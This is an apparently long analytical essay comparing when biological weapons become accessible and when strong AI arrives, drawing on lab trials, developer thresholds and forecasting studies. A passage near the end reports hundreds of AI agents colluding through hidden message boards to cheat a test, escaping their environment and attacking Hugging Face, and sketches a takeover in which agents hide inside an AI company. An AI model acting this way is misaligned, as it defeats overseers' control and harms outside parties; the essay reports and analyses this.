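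All three core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a considerable increase.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the whole sample, but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get further, although it didn't help more of them reach the end.

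After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. An analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less weight than a planned one, but this one used far more information than a count of the nine people who finished.

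The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected many more to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter to a government.

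The study was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so a real novice would have faced more obstacles. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker could do both and take longer than the study's eight weeks.

Better AI could remove some of the reasons for failure. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group grew less confident that the models were helping them. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors.

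*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the AI frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. It also reports that 2026 models give correct recommendations where the older ones were wrong. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help a novice. The size of the difference is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models and a novice with correct advice must still do the work by hand.

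The trial's results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, which supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye. But nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus, which fits the view that a sequence of laboratory steps is much harder than any single step.

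### What AI developers report

AI companies test their own models for biological danger, and their conclusions have become less reassuring. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

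In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in July it did the same for Claude Opus 5. It called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Treating a model as having a capability is a precaution, and doesn't necessarily show that a science graduate with the model could make a weapon. The Active Site trial doesn't contradict the CB-1 decisions, because these models are about a year newer than most of those in the trial.

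Whether a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test seems considerably harder to meet. A model could now be of real use to a moderately resourced team with expert backing and remain below CB-2.

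The evidence behind these decisions is also thin. Reviewing the decision on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. Those exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Unlike tests of a model's abilities, Anthropic's September report on misuse describes what users did. It contains five cases of research that could support biological weapons development, all involving working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and most of the work could also have served medicine. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

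How much the scientists gained depended on the model. One, who was studying a virus with pandemic potential, could use only Anthropic's weakest models for the work, and Anthropic judged that these provided mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are good evidence that scientists in state-linked institutions want to use leading AI models for sensitive biology, but Anthropic chose the examples and withheld the details, so nobody else can judge how serious they were.

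### Viruses designed by AI

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge, but researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used another type of AI to create new viruses. Their models, called Evo, learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers used Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then made the viruses in the laboratory. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that 16 of the designs infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The team first described the work in September 2025.

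Moulange calls this the first time an AI-designed genome has proved both new and functional. He says some of the viruses worked better than the best natural ones, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from any known virus. Designers are therefore no longer limited to what evolution has produced, at least for very small organisms.

Axios reports that creating a virus that targets bacteria is still many steps from creating one that targets people, and that the AI-designed viruses took a huge amount of manual laboratory work. Kaelber thinks AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from scratch. The phage result is consistent with this, since a genome that is 93% like a natural one is a variation on an existing virus. Some biologists who have worked with both AI and virus design are even more dismissive, which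 Kaelber considers complacent.

For now, this work expands what a well-equipped laboratory could do more than it expands the number of people who could do it. Specialists at leading institutions made the phages.

### Why AI helps some people more than others

A novice lacks something at every stage, so good advice on one stage doesn't solve the problems at the others. Novices also struggle to use the advice. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily. Real plots have so far had simple aims. Last year, police in India investigated a doctor and others suspected of using chatbots to learn how to make a toxin. According to Digi24, it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped them.

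A trained scientist may lack only one or two things, such as experience with a particular technique. They know what to ask, and they can tell when an answer is wrong. The same improvement in AI could therefore matter more to them than to a novice, even if it raises their test scores less. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

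The number of people in each group also matters. Suppose 1,000 untrained people want to attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and 10 trained scientists want to attack, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 from the novices and 0.1 from the scientists. If AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed and doubles the scientists' chances, it adds 0.09 expected successful attacks by novices and 0.1 by scientists. These figures are invented, but they show that a large uplift for novices can add less risk than a smaller uplift for scientists.

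States need the least help with known weapons. In their latest annual assessment, quoted by Axios, US intelligence agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents. AI could save such states time or help them develop something new. That would increase the biological danger, but it wouldn't make the weapons accessible to small groups unless somebody stole or leaked the results. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's Covid-19 response under President Biden, told Axios that his greatest worry is an accidental release from a deliberate programme.

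The best evidence about AI in the laboratory comes from studies of novices, the people least likely to succeed in making a weapon. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing trained scientists with and without AI, though AI would probably bring them within reach of a weapon first.

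## Could the two threats mature at about the same time?

The two threats could mature at about the same time, and AI is the main reason to expect it. If AI models take over most of the thinking behind laboratory work, biological weapons could become accessible within a few years of strong AI, before or after it. But the gap could be longer, because the need for hands-on laboratory work and materials may still limit access to biological weapons after strong AI arrives. Published estimates give little direct help, because forecasters have mostly estimated how likely the two harms are, not when the two capabilities will arrive.

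### The argument for similar timescales

Strong AI and accessible biological weapons both depend on tools that are quickly becoming better and cheaper, and AI also speeds up biology. Anything that makes strong AI arrive sooner should therefore make accessible biological weapons arrive sooner too, so their arrival dates are correlated.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presents a popular version of this argument. In its scenario, a powerful model suggests changes that would make a known pathogen more dangerous, and somebody makes the modified pathogen with gene-editing tools, which are getting cheaper and which Axios calls "a separate technology accelerating with AI". Axios reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private says their greatest worry is a killer pathogen, but it calls the scenario plausible rather than likely. The leaders' agreement is weak evidence about the timing, since most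 of them know far more about AI than about biological weapons.

The falling price of DNA sequencing and the growth in METR's time horizons are good evidence that both sets of tools are improving. But rapid progress in two fields doesn't mean that both will mature at the same time. Suppose two technologies each double in performance every year. If one has to improve eightfold and the other a thousandfold, the first needs three years and the second about ten.

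AI speeds up some parts of biological work, but it is doubtful that it speeds up others. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, identifies three technical barriers to an attack by a very small group: identifying a pathogen that would spread, acquiring the skills to build it, and obtaining materials and working for months without anyone noticing. AI could plausibly help with all three, but most directly where the obstacle is a lack of information.

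Critics of the argument reply that better software does not speed up laboratory work, make materials easier to obtain or give more people the intent to cause harm. A better AI model does not make cells grow faster, and a supplier that refuses an order will still refuse it. In the Active Site trial, access to mid-2025 models did not help more novices finish the core laboratory tasks.

This reply is only partly convincing for laboratory work. AI can shorten a project by reducing the number of failed experiments, even if each experiment takes as long as before. If a project would take twenty rounds of two weeks each, and better advice cuts that to five rounds, it ends after ten weeks instead of forty. A machine that could do nearly all intellectual work would presumably give such advice, and might also direct laboratory robots. The reply is stronger for materials, because governments and suppliers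 can restrict access to them no matter how good AI becomes.

Attacks depend on intent, but a weapon can be accessible even if nobody wants to make it. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted anybody would have much use for a biological weapon, because such weapons are costly and attackers can't aim them. But most teams expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. A lack of intent could therefore keep the annual risk low for decades after the capability arrives.

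The dates could also be correlated for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness in biology. A major war or a long recession might delay both. But cheaper laboratory services could make weapons accessible even if AI stopped improving, which would weaken the correlation.

### A worked example

Let A be the year in which strong AI arrives and B the year in which biological weapons become accessible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A has a mean of 2033 and a standard deviation of 8 years, that B has a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 6 years, and that both are normally distributed. The gap B − A then has a mean of three years, and its variance is

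Var(B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the dates.

If the dates are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the gap is 64 + 36 = 100, so its standard deviation is ten years. There is then a 38% chance that biology comes first (a negative gap) and a 37% chance that the dates fall within five years of each other.

If the correlation is 0.8, the variance falls to 100 − 76.8 = 23.2 and the standard deviation to about 4.8 years. The probability that biology comes first drops to 27%, and the probability that the dates fall within five years of each other rises to 61%. The correlation makes the gap more likely to be close to its average of three years, without changing either average date.

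It follows that correlation makes the dates closer only if their averages are already close. Suppose that materials and laboratory work hold biology back by another ten years, so that B has a mean of 2046:

| Mean date for accessible weapons | Correlation | Biology first | Within five years of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 0 | 38% | 37% |
| 2036 | 0.8 | 27% | 61% |
| 2046 | 0 | 10% | 18% |
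| 2046 | 0.8 | 0.3% | 5% |

With the later date, a strong correlation makes near-simultaneous arrival less likely, because it makes a long gap more certain. Anyone who argues that the threats will mature together must therefore show both that AI speeds up biology and that the average dates are close.

The correlation also determines how much news about AI should change a biological forecast. With a correlation of 0.8 and the original means, each year that strong AI arrives ahead of its expected date makes the expected date for accessible biological weapons 0.6 years earlier (0.8 × 6/8). If strong AI arrived in 2028, five years early, the expected date for accessible weapons would move from 2036 to 2033. If the two dates were independent, it would stay at 2036.

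Normal distributions are convenient but unrealistic. The one for strong AI puts about a 23% probability on arrival before 2027, and neither allows for the possibility that the technology never arrives. A single correlation also doesn't show which development affects the other. A more realistic model might set B to the earlier of two dates: when weapons would become accessible without strong AI, or when strong AI arrives plus a delay for laboratory work and materials. The argument would then depend mainly on the length of that delay, about which there is very little evidence.

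### One set of dated thresholds

A forecast posted online in the second half of 2025 covered four levels of biological help from general AI models. Its author thought models could already provide the first, which was expertise that a team with some trained scientists lacked. The median dates for the other three were late 2025 for substantial help with known weapons for novices, late 2026 for help with new weapons for experts, and early 2028 for help with new weapons for novices. The author expected the last of these shortly before strong AI, so the forecast is a clear example of the view that the two threats will mature at about the same time.

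It is hard to judge whether the late-2025 date was right. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out this level of help, and it later treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached its similar CB-1 threshold. Both were precautionary judgments rather than laboratory findings.

The late-2026 date relied on METR's time horizons. The author expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by about April 2026, and with high reliability by the end of the year. The forecast for completing them half the time roughly held, since METR was measuring horizons longer than eight hours by May. But Anthropic judged that its June and July models had not reached CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. The early-2028 date has not yet come.

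So far, AI has advanced on the forecast schedule, but nobody can say whether the biological thresholds have been met on time, because the forecast tied each one to what companies declare and how models perform on software. To find out whether AI progress makes biological weapons accessible, researchers need a threshold they can check in a laboratory.

### From a capability to an annual risk

Righetti's GovAI report defines such thresholds and estimates how much the risk would rise if AI crossed them. It concerns attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation. An attack counts if it causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

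The main scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI would have to add ten percentage points to the share of science or engineering graduates who can build a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. Neither condition requires strong AI, so the biological risk could jump before strong AI arrives.

In simplified form, the model for each group of people is

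annual risk = N × P(able) × P(not stopped) × P(tries that year) × P(epidemic),

where N is the size of the group and each probability assumes the ones before it. Righetti calculates this for three groups and adds the results:

- **Laboratory biologists with doctorates:** There are about 150,000. He puts the share able to build the virus at 20% now and 40% with AI.
- **People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering:** There are about 20 million. The share rises from 1% to 11%.
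- **Others:** There are about 200 million. The share rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus now without being stopped by the authorities or suppliers, and that 981,000 could with AI. He assumes that about 0.3 per million of the biologists and at most 0.06 per million of the others would try in a given year. In his model, AI doubles the rate of attempts among non-biologists, and about one attack in five becomes an epidemic.

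The annual risk rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The pool of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because the newcomers are less likely to attack than the biologists. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% a year without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. Their typical 90% ranges overlapped, at 0.01% to 1% without the capabilities and 0.1% to 3.3% with them.

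Based on the reviewers' median estimates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in twenty years is 2% if AI never crosses the thresholds, about 7% if it crosses them after ten years, and 11% if it crosses them immediately. A forecaster who knew the exact date of the crossing would therefore still face a wide range of outcomes.

The rate of attempts is the weakest part of the model. The annual risk is proportional to this rate, and there are too few known cases to rule out a tenfold error in it. Righetti's figures also assume that nobody adds new safeguards as AI improves. However, they leave out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating them as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities.

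### The two risks in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both risks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, who made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them between June and October. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for AI. Those for engineered pathogens come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

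| Outcome by 2100 | Group | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.8% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Specialists in that risk | 12% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Specialists in that risk | 3% | 1% |

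Both groups considered AI more likely than engineered pathogens to cause each outcome. Their estimates for AI were about 3 to 4 times as high in three of the four comparisons, but the superforecasters' estimate for extinction was 38 times as high.

The figures in the pathogen column deserve less weight than those in the AI column, particularly the specialists' 1% for extinction. Participants discussed the AI questions for months, but answered the pathogen questions in a single survey without giving reasons, because the institute's funders worried that discussion might spread dangerous information. About 30 AI specialists gave final forecasts, compared with only seven specialists in biological risk.

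The forecasts for earlier years bear more directly on timing. The AI specialists gave a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100, which places about 40% of the century's risk before 2050. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the specialists' medians were 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which places nearly 80% of the risk before 2050. The probabilities themselves can't be compared directly because the death thresholds differ, but the specialists of 2022 seem to have expected the biological danger to come earlier than the one from AI.

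They might not say so now, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most forecasts of strong AI have since moved earlier. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, assuming strong AI arrived by 2070. The same people had put it at 0.225% without that assumption. For the AI specialists, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. The lower estimates therefore partly reflected doubt that strong AI would arrive soon, not only confidence that it would be safe.

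Some of the biological answers are also hard to reconcile. The median specialist expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, but the specialists' median estimate was an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by then. The institute suggests some participants may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster. They may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

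### How much the tournament's numbers can support

Four months of argument barely changed the participants' views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if people had been carefully weighing subtle evidence, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some of the short-range questions have since resolved, but the results cannot show whether the more worried or less worried participants are right about 2100.

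The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This correlation between people's opinions does not support the similar-timescales argument, which is about the dates of events, because a pessimist may rate every danger highly even if the dangers are unrelated.

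Readers of the announcement raised further doubts. One pointed to the institute's survey of the general public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied that this effect was probably smaller for people used to thinking about probabilities, but did not know how much smaller. Another reader noted that about 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists who attended may know more about the subject, or may have joined the movement because they were already worried.

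For a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, so an average of the two would match almost nobody's opinion.

### Ord's estimates and their critics

The best-known pair of estimates comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord counts the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his figures should be somewhat higher than the tournament's for extinction alone. But Hadshar's comparison shows a much larger gap, with Ord's estimates about 26 times the superforecasters' median for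 AI and about 330 times their median for pathogens.

Ord's case about pathogens rests partly on falling costs. As techniques spread, more people can use them, and the chance grows that one of them wants to cause a worldwide disaster. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this doesn't justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he accepts that biotechnology is advancing quickly and that laboratories have accidents, but he finds no argument in Ord's book that these facts lead to a permanent catastrophe. A thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths, which would leave about 99% of humanity alive.

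Thorstad also thinks Ord describes the Soviet programme selectively, stressing its thousands of scientists and its stockpiles but not its failure to produce a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He disputes Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. One reader replied that Ord's 1 in 30 estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. That is possible, but it makes the estimate hard to support as well as hard to refute.

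Most of this criticism concerns whether a pathogen could end civilisation, so it is a much weaker objection to the claim that a small group may one day be able to kill millions. But Thorstad also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expected any terrorist attack to use an imperfect pathogen and crude delivery, and to cause far fewer casualties than popular scenarios suggest. Their study predates the AI models that now outscore virologists on troubleshooting tests, so it is weaker evidence about the 2030s than about the past.

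Sceptics make a similar point about AI. According to Hadshar's summary of the tournament's debates, they argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. These are good reasons to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but they are little help in estimating when AI might become able to cause a lesser disaster.

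### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Participants estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030.

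The study's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than the tournament's. An event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts' average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, assuming organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to about 12%.

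Neither figure is an estimate for biological weapons. The weapons category also covers malicious software and autonomous, chemical, nuclear and other weapons, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Axios quotes the 12% figures in an article about killer pathogens, so a reader could easily mistake them for the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Adding the two figures would also be wrong because, as Saeri and colleagues note, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both categories.

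The Delphi study presents its results as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The GovAI reviewers' estimates are much lower. Even if AI had already crossed both of Righetti's thresholds, the reviewers' median of 0.6% a year would imply only about a 3% chance over five years of an epidemic started by a very small group, and the epidemic would need to kill only 10,000 people to count. States, larger groups and other weapons could account for some of the difference, but the Delphi study gives no way to tell how much.

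## Why might AI risk be harder to predict than biological risk?

The form that harm would take is probably harder to predict for AI than for biological weapons, which also makes the severity of AI harm harder to estimate. It is less clear that the likelihood of harm is harder to predict for AI, because large biological attacks have no track record either. Timing may be harder to predict for accessible biological weapons than for strong AI.

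### Four ways a forecast can fail

A forecaster can be wrong about when a capability arrives, what form the harm takes, how likely it is and how bad it is. Getting one of these right doesn't prevent getting the others wrong. For example, engineers in an earthquake zone may know which bridges would fall in an earthquake without knowing in which decade it will happen.

Forecasts of when strong AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. But few people have published any date for accessible biological weapons, and evidence about them comes in more slowly. Researchers can test a new AI model within weeks, whereas nobody appears to have repeated the largest laboratory trial of novices with models newer than mid-2025. When biological weapons become accessible also depends partly on progress in AI, which makes the date more uncertain.

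A biological attack works by making people ill, so its form is easier to anticipate. A dangerous AI system would have many more options. Bengio expects, for example, that organised criminals would take well-paid work without knowing that an AI was the client.

Experts can agree that a risk is rising without agreeing on how likely it is. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% figure measures agreement about the direction of the risk and doesn't give a probability that somebody will develop such a weapon.

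Forecasts of the worst outcomes don't show that AI is less predictable either. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction from engineered pathogens than about extinction from AI, though few specialists in biological risk took part.

The argument that AI is less predictable has four premises, and Bengio makes a version of each:

1. No past AI catastrophe supplies a base rate.
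2. A capable AI can choose its own means, whereas biology and epidemiology limit what a pathogen can do.
3. AI research can speed itself up.
4. Developers may discover a model's abilities only after they have trained it.

### Two base rates of zero

No AI system has caused a disaster with mass deaths, and no known biological attack since the Second World War has killed 100,000 people. The base rate, or how often such events have happened in the past, is zero for both, so forecasters have no frequency to start from.

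The biological record limits estimates of annual risk more than the AI record does because it is much longer. With a constant annual risk of 3.7%, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without an attack, so a much higher risk is hard to reconcile with the record. If capable AI agents have existed for three years, then by the same test, the lack of a catastrophe is compatible with an annual risk of up to 63%, so the AI record rules out almost no estimates.

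This advantage for biology is smaller than it looks. The median expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 0.3% a year and 1.5% with more capable AI, are both well below 3.7%, so forecasters can't use the historical record to choose between them. Most of the 80 years also came before cheap DNA synthesis and capable AI models, so the assumption of a constant risk fails for the years forecasters most need to predict.

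The long record of natural pandemics provides a lot of evidence about how diseases spread and kill, though little about how often people will attack with biological weapons.

### What a pathogen can do and what an AI can choose

In the simplest model of an epidemic, everybody mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, then satisfies

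z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is the average number of people whom one case infects at the start. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease. A disease with an R of 2 that killed 1% of those infected would kill about 65 million of the world's 8.2 billion people.

Epidemiologists have a short list of quantities they would have to measure to predict an epidemic, even though an engineered pathogen might have an R or a fatality rate that nobody has seen before, and populations change their behaviour. Nobody has a similarly short list for an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio calls the dangers of autonomous superhuman AI "inherently difficult to predict" because people struggle to predict the behaviour of anything much smarter than they are.

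His reason applies better to the form of the harm than to its likelihood. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

An incident in July 2026 shows how an AI's choice of means can surprise even specialists. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent investigators. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes what she had got wrong at the start:

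- **Scale:** She expected that a few agents had broken out separately, or that the test had involved a deliberate team. In fact, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, and some 700 of them worked together on the attack.
- **Communication:** She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other and thought the report might be garbled. The main message board held over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week, and it was one of several.
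- **Aims:** She thought that the agents wanted the answers to their exercises, as Fortune (2026) had also reported. But they already had a general way to get the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got them.
- **Mutual help:** Some agents risked failing their own exercises so that the group could learn something, often after other agents had pressed them to.

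The agents had an ordinary goal, passing a test, and developers already knew that AI models sometimes cheat. Cotra writes that six months earlier, the typical public example of cheating was a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer. She had not foreseen how the agents would organise themselves to cheat.

Part of the incident was foreseeable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Cotra also began with little more than public reports, so some of her surprise came from not knowing what OpenAI had yet to disclose. The case is stronger evidence that outsiders are poorly informed than that nobody could have predicted an escape. But neither the missed signs nor the limited disclosure accounts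 for the surprising cooperation among hundreds of agents.

Cotra now thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that this might end in a takeover. One reader asked how a takeover would happen, listing possibilities that included extraordinary persuasion, a sudden robot coup and the threat of a biological or nuclear attack. Cotra's scenario begins with agents gaining control of the company's systems and the development of later models. Her scenario extrapolates from very few cases, so it is a weak basis for predicting a date, but the range of possible routes illustrates why it is so hard to forecast how a takeover would happen.

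Comparing an AI system with a pathogen is partly unfair, because a person or a government decides whether to use the pathogen, and those decisions are also hard to predict. An international ban on biological weapons dates from the 1970s, but Think Global Health notes that the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa later pursued them in secret. Bettelheim and Owens report Anthropic's conclusion that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. They also write that no one can know for certain how some AI systems will act. Forecasters therefore face hidden decisions in both cases.

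People have long experience of human motives and know that very few people want to cause mass deaths, but they have only a few years' experience of AI agents. However, researchers can run an AI model thousands of times and study what it does, which they can't do with a foreign weapons programme.

Some of AI's unpredictability also comes from how developers choose to design it. Experts told Bettelheim and Owens that they would prefer systems built for particular research purposes, such as AlphaFold, to agents that plan and act independently.

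The same uncertainty could affect biological risk if scientists let AI agents run research. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained the materials or released a pathogen. But it warns that agents with broad research goals and weak oversight may take dangerous steps their supervisors did not anticipate. Forecasts of biological risk would then have to account for the behaviour of AI systems as well as people.

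### AI research that speeds itself up

Bengio points out that superhuman AI could create even smarter versions of itself, which no earlier technology could do. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, a US think tank, the signatories also claimed that the companies are close to fully automating this research. They can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they are probably more worried than colleagues who didn't sign.

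Self-acceleration makes dates harder to predict because small differences in the rate add up. Suppose that some measure of AI ability has just begun a doubling that will take d months, and that each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T = d × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f),

or simply n × d if f is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes four months, the results are as follows:

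| Each doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 8.4 months | 64 months |
| The same time | 8.0 months | 40 months |
| 10% less time | 7.6 months | 26 months |
| 20% less time | 7.2 months | 18 months |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by little more than a month, which measurement error could easily hide, but after ten doublings the gap is almost four years. A forecast can therefore fit recent data well and still be badly wrong about the date.

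The main counterevidence is that aggregate AI performance has followed measured trends for years, even as companies changed their methods. METR's time horizons are the best-known example. These trends are a good reason to think that AI progress is more predictable than headlines about sudden advances suggest. f may also stay close to 1 if shortages of chips or money, or slow experiments, offset the help from AI.

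But a trend in average performance isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. Somebody could have correctly forecast how long a task agents would manage in July 2026 without expecting hundreds of them to cooperate in an attack.

Faster AI progress may also speed up biology, so self-acceleration is a reason to widen biological forecasts too.

### Abilities that developers discover late

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and many tasks, rather than programming its abilities one by one, and then test it to find out what it can do. Other people may also add abilities after its release. Bengio cites Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot model into an agent that pursued goals.

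Such surprises changed Bengio's own forecast. He used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he changed this to 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence. He had not anticipated that models would learn so much simply from being larger. The surprise moved his dates earlier and left him more certain about the timing, narrowing his range from 80 years to 15.

Biology produces surprises too, and mirror life is the most striking recent example.

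### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with "right-handed" building blocks for DNA and "left-handed" ones for proteins. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely from the opposite forms. It doesn't exist, and evolution could not produce it from existing life, but scientists might one day be able to build it.

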